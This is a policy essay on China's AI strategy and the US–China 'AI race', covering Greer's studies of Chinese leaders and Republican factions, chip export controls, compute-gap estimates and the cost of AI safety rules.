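In 2024 Greer warned readers that the Chinese plan was "not all about AI". Xi's early statements about a new revolution owed more to Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who had forecast a "fourth industrial revolution" well before ChatGPT. When Chinese leaders mentioned AI, Greer wrote, they put it in a long list with materials science, plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and Xi favored none of these.

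Xi's June 2024 speech fits that description well, since he named AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together as "emerging all at once". But Greer's claim was already too strong when he made it. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reported that Xi had gathered the Politburo in October 2018 to study AI and called it "a vital driving force" for the new revolution. He said developing it faster was a strategic question that would decide whether China could grasp its opportunities.

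AI's standing has risen since then. The Politburo held a second study session on it in April 2025, and Xi now called it a strategic technology "leading" the new revolution. At that point AI was the only science and technology subject with two such sessions, according to *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) by the consultancy Trivium China.

On 17 July 2026 Xi went further in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He said the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each enabled a giant leap in development. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" that was moving "from the digital world into the physical world". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considered the speech one of Xi's most significant public statements on AI.

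Anyone opening an AI conference is likely to praise AI, and Xi was speaking partly to foreigners. Greer's method treats what a leader tells his own officials and scientists as better evidence. Xi's speech of 8 July can be fairly compared with his June 2024 speech because both were given to the same kind of audience. This time, AI was the only technology he discussed when he described the technological revolution, and he covered its data, computing power and algorithms at some length. But when he assigned work, he again listed several technologies, naming AI alongside quantum technology and the life sciences, followed by chips, advanced manufacturing and exploration of the deep sea, deep space and the deep earth.

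Xi now gives AI a special place, but within a much broader programme. The industry is still small compared with his hopes for it. In Shanghai he valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at 1 trillion yuan or more. One trillion yuan would be less than 1 percent of the country's annual output, even if all of it counted as output. He expects the larger gains to come from using AI in other industries, and on 8 July he told scientists to use it in their research. He did not mention AGI, the human-level AI that many Americans assume both countries are racing to build.

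## American China policy and the AI race: the 2025 report and the wider debate

In early 2025, as Donald Trump began his second term, Greer turned from studying what Chinese leaders believe to studying what American Republicans believe about China. For *Obscurity by Design* (Greer, 2025), he held more than thirty off-the-record interviews with congressional aides, think-tank researchers, former Trump officials and people about to join the new administration. He compared their answers with four years of public debate and sorted the arguments into eight schools of thought.

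The schools are types of argument, not organised factions. Many people belong to more than one, and politicians, including Trump, move between them. Greer tried to make the best case for each and gave all eight roughly equal space, so his map shows which arguments Republicans make but not how many accept each one. Readers can't check the anonymous interviews, though Greer often pairs them with public statements by named people.

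Four of the schools concern geopolitics and four the economy. Greer kept the two debates apart because the people involved did. Those who worked on economic policy told him they left military questions to Elbridge Colby, who became under secretary of defense, while security specialists said that currency and trade were beyond their responsibilities. As senators, Marco Rubio and JD Vance supported almost the same industrial policy, but Greer found it hard to imagine Vance sponsoring the human rights bills on Hong Kong and the Uyghurs that Rubio was proud of.

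### How strong is the United States?

Greer's interviewees agreed that China was America's most important foreign problem, but their biggest disagreement was about their own country. Pessimists pointed to ships, steel output and interest on the federal debt, and concluded that the United States must either concentrate on China or back away from conflict with it. Optimists saw the same trends as the result of bad decisions that Trump could reverse.

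Optimists said, for example, that aid to Ukraine was cheap and took little that Taiwan needed. Pessimists replied that the National Security Council has limited time to meet and that Washington can manage only a few large tasks at a time.

Greer also separated people who judge foreign policy by the power it brings from those who judge it by their values. This gave him four schools:

- Primacists are optimists concerned with power. They think America's alliances make it stronger, and they would rather expand its means than reduce its aims.
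- Prioritizers also care about power but doubt that America can ever force China to submit. They would accept a stable détente, and think even that requires putting China ahead of every other threat.
- Crusaders are optimists who want to defend a liberal order. They blame China's conduct on its communist system, so they don't expect a lasting compromise.
- Culture Warriors are pessimists whose main opponent is the American establishment. They see the international order as its extension abroad, and most would settle for a modest foreign policy and détente with China.

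Members of several schools suspected the others of hiding their motives. Primacists and Crusaders told Greer that the Prioritizers were really isolationists. Greer thought these suspicions were overblown, but he noted that everyone seemed to think arguments about power would persuade Trump more than arguments about ideals.

### Technology or factories?

The economic debate matters more for AI. In the version of the study on FPRI's website, Greer divides Republicans first by what they think America must be best at. Some believe that wealth and military strength come from new technology, and they cite Europe's weaker productivity as a warning of what happens when a country's technology companies fall behind. Most of them list several industries, such as robotics, semiconductors, batteries and biotechnology, and only the most extreme concentrate on AI.

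Others want a wider revival of manufacturing. They argue that new industries grow out of old ones, which supply skilled workers and parts, as when Chinese phone companies began making electric car batteries. They also expect that a war with China would be long and would require steel and ships as well as software. They doubt that another boom in Silicon Valley would do much for Detroit or Buffalo, or that voters there would keep supporting a hard line on China without some benefit.

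Greer then asks whether each group trusts the government to direct the economy.

| School | What America should build | How |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | A broad manufacturing base | Subsidies and targeted industrial policy |
| Trade Warriors | A broad manufacturing base | Tariffs, which need few officials and give leverage over other governments |
| Techno-nationalists | A few advanced technologies, quickly | State support for those technologies |
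| Dynamists | New technology from private companies | Deregulation and a reformed civil service, with tariffs in a minor role |

Nearly all of them accepted some export controls, Washington's legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. But Greer lists controls on chips, along with "the true stakes of the AI race", among the disputes that cut across his schools. Readers therefore can't infer from someone's place among the Dynamists or Techno-nationalists whether that person would support selling Nvidia's chips to China, which limits the map's use for AI policy.

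Greer found more broadly that much of the debate about China is really about something else. In three of the four economic schools, the real target was often free-market economics, and China served as a model to copy or a threat to invoke. He writes that these groups would want essentially the same policies even if the Communist Party collapsed tomorrow. The exception was the Techno-nationalists who had worked in national security, for whom China itself was the problem. Greer also found that his interviewees rarely considered how Beijing might respond to American policy. None brought it up, though all could discuss it when he asked.

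### One chip and several purposes

Greer warned that officials could agree on a policy while wanting incompatible things from it. One might support tariffs to correct the trade balance, another to weaken the Chinese government and a third to have something to give up in negotiations. Once China offers a deal, these officials can't all get what they want.

People who wanted America to win the AI race also disagreed about chip exports. David Feith, a former Trump official, testified in June 2026 that computing power was China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race" and that export controls exist to preserve the American advantage. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted to win by getting the world to run on American technology. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have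 a reason to build its own.

Trump treated access to American chips as something to sell, and in December 2025 he said he would license exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* lists terms including a cap on shipments at half of US sales and a 25 percent tariff payable to the Treasury. Because the government collects the tariff only when it lets chips into China, it can't use the control both to raise money and to keep those chips out. According to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

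How much that matters depends partly on how soon one expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The closer it is, the more a country gives up by selling its rival chips now. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* used this reasoning to defend the sales, but its premise that AI progress had reached a plateau was wrong.

### What happened to the map

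In 2025 the United States and China kept adding restrictions on each other, then negotiated to remove them. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of the year the administration was declining to answer Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting the truce. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) attributes this caution to China's own controls on rare earths, which many American manufacturers need. Greer's interviewees had hardly thought about Chinese retaliation, but it had changed American policy within a year.

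By April 2026 the administration's China hawks were suffering "severe cognitive dissonance", according to a former official quoted in *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks* (Drezner, 2026). They were under orders not to disturb the truce, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was enforcing. The Prioritizers had something like the détente they wanted, but not the focus on China that was supposed to secure it, because Trump had gone to war with Iran.

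Policy changed again in November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and called the chips "super intelligence" chips. The rule has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for chips in any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to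 AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports.

Bessent's department had gone from protecting the truce to writing a major chip restriction. On the day the government released the rule, Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi. Asked about tension between the Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, he said he understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This fits Greer's description of a president who keeps rival advisers and chooses between them one dispute at a time. Greer's forecast that no victory in Trump's circle would be permanent has held up, but it was so broad that almost any outcome would have fit it.

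### A race to superintelligence

Members of this administration regularly describe AI as a race. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". People mean different things by "AI race", and Greer's research on China is relevant to each meaning. The connections drawn here are inferences that Greer has not made himself and might not accept.

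Few others have made such connections either. McCarter's essay on biology and China's prospects is the clearest published use of Greer's work in a debate about AI. Transformer's article on the race covers whether Beijing wants AGI and quotes several China specialists, but doesn't cite Greer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the AI race could be decisive in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear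 weapons. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give the democracies time to slow down and make their systems safe. He thought a treaty was unlikely to hold because each side would fear that the other was about to break it.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he didn't know the Party's intentions, but he assumed that it would make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI". Greer's work gives a reason to take that assumption seriously, because the Party already believes that whoever leads a technological revolution dominates the age that follows. If its leaders became convinced that AGI was that revolution, they would have reason to put it ahead of almost everything else. But Greer's evidence suggests that they are not convinced yet. They are still spreading their effort over many technologies and aiming for 2035, which would be strange if they expected a lead of months to be decisive.

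### The gap in computing power

Aschenbrenner also thought China's ability to build could make it a serious competitor. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest AI projects more than chips, and China is very good at both. So far chips have been the tighter limit. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

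The estimate was computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

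The national figures are lopsided too, and they are a better comparison than two sites because China could spread its chips over many medium-sized data centres. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to relieve much of that shortage by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times in 2026.

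Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months. One reason is that Chinese companies have used American technology. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and Chinese companies have trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. The November rule may widen it further.

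More of the world's elite AI researchers also now work in China than in the United States, according to a Carnegie China study reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). This fits the rise of Chinese science that Greer described in his 2026 speech, and it suggests that chips are holding China back more than any lack of talent.

### Is China running the same race?

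American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are instead racing towards "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", meaning cheaper models, wider use and AI built into machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities.

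In Greer's reading of Party documents, Xi treats AI as part of a broader programme to transform industry, which supports the part about priorities. If Greer is right to doubt that software can transform an economy, factories and robots would also be a sensible place to compete. But he describes a government that wants to lead a scientific revolution, a bigger ambition than making good use of other people's inventions. Some of China's emphasis on efficiency may simply reflect its shortage of chips. If that shortage eased, Chinese companies might build enormous data centres too.

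Transformer goes further and argues that the race is largely a story that American companies tell for their own benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. Transformer also finds no mention of AGI in China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, and no attempt by the government to gather the country's computing power for a single project. In the newest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

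Greer's interviews strengthen the argument about motives. He found Republicans using China to promote economic policies they would have wanted anyway, and technology companies probably sometimes do the same. A self-interested claim can still be true, though. Transformer argues persuasively that Beijing has no crash programme for AGI, but is less convincing when it treats the idea of a race for decisive advantage as a fiction. The Party has its own theory of a decisive technological contest, which Chinese leaders didn't get from American lobbyists. In that theory, the contest takes decades and AI is only one part of it.

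### What safety rules would cost

A common argument against regulating AI is that it would make America lose the race with China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that there is a race and estimates how safety rules would affect it. The main American bills of 2025 asked large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that delay and added complexity would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he allows another 1 percent for future rules. By his estimate, that combined 2 percent would reduce an American lead of 10 to 1 in computing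 power to about 9.8 to 1.

Chip sales matter far more by Alexander's figures. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales could reduce the advantage to about 2 to 1. Alexander finds it odd that some of the people who most feared safety rules would make America lose the race also supported selling chips to China.

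Alexander thinks China has chosen to follow closely behind America in AI models for about ten years while it builds its own chips and puts AI to work faster. The long timetable Greer found in Party documents fits this account, but the Party's belief in the rewards of leaping first conflicts with it. Following may therefore be a temporary necessity for China rather than its preferred strategy.

Alexander's cost estimate is convincing for the bills he considered, but it doesn't cover rules that would make companies stop. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If the DeepSeek researchers are right, the actual lead is three to six months. Publishing a safety policy would barely reduce that lead, but the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary at a critical moment could eliminate it.
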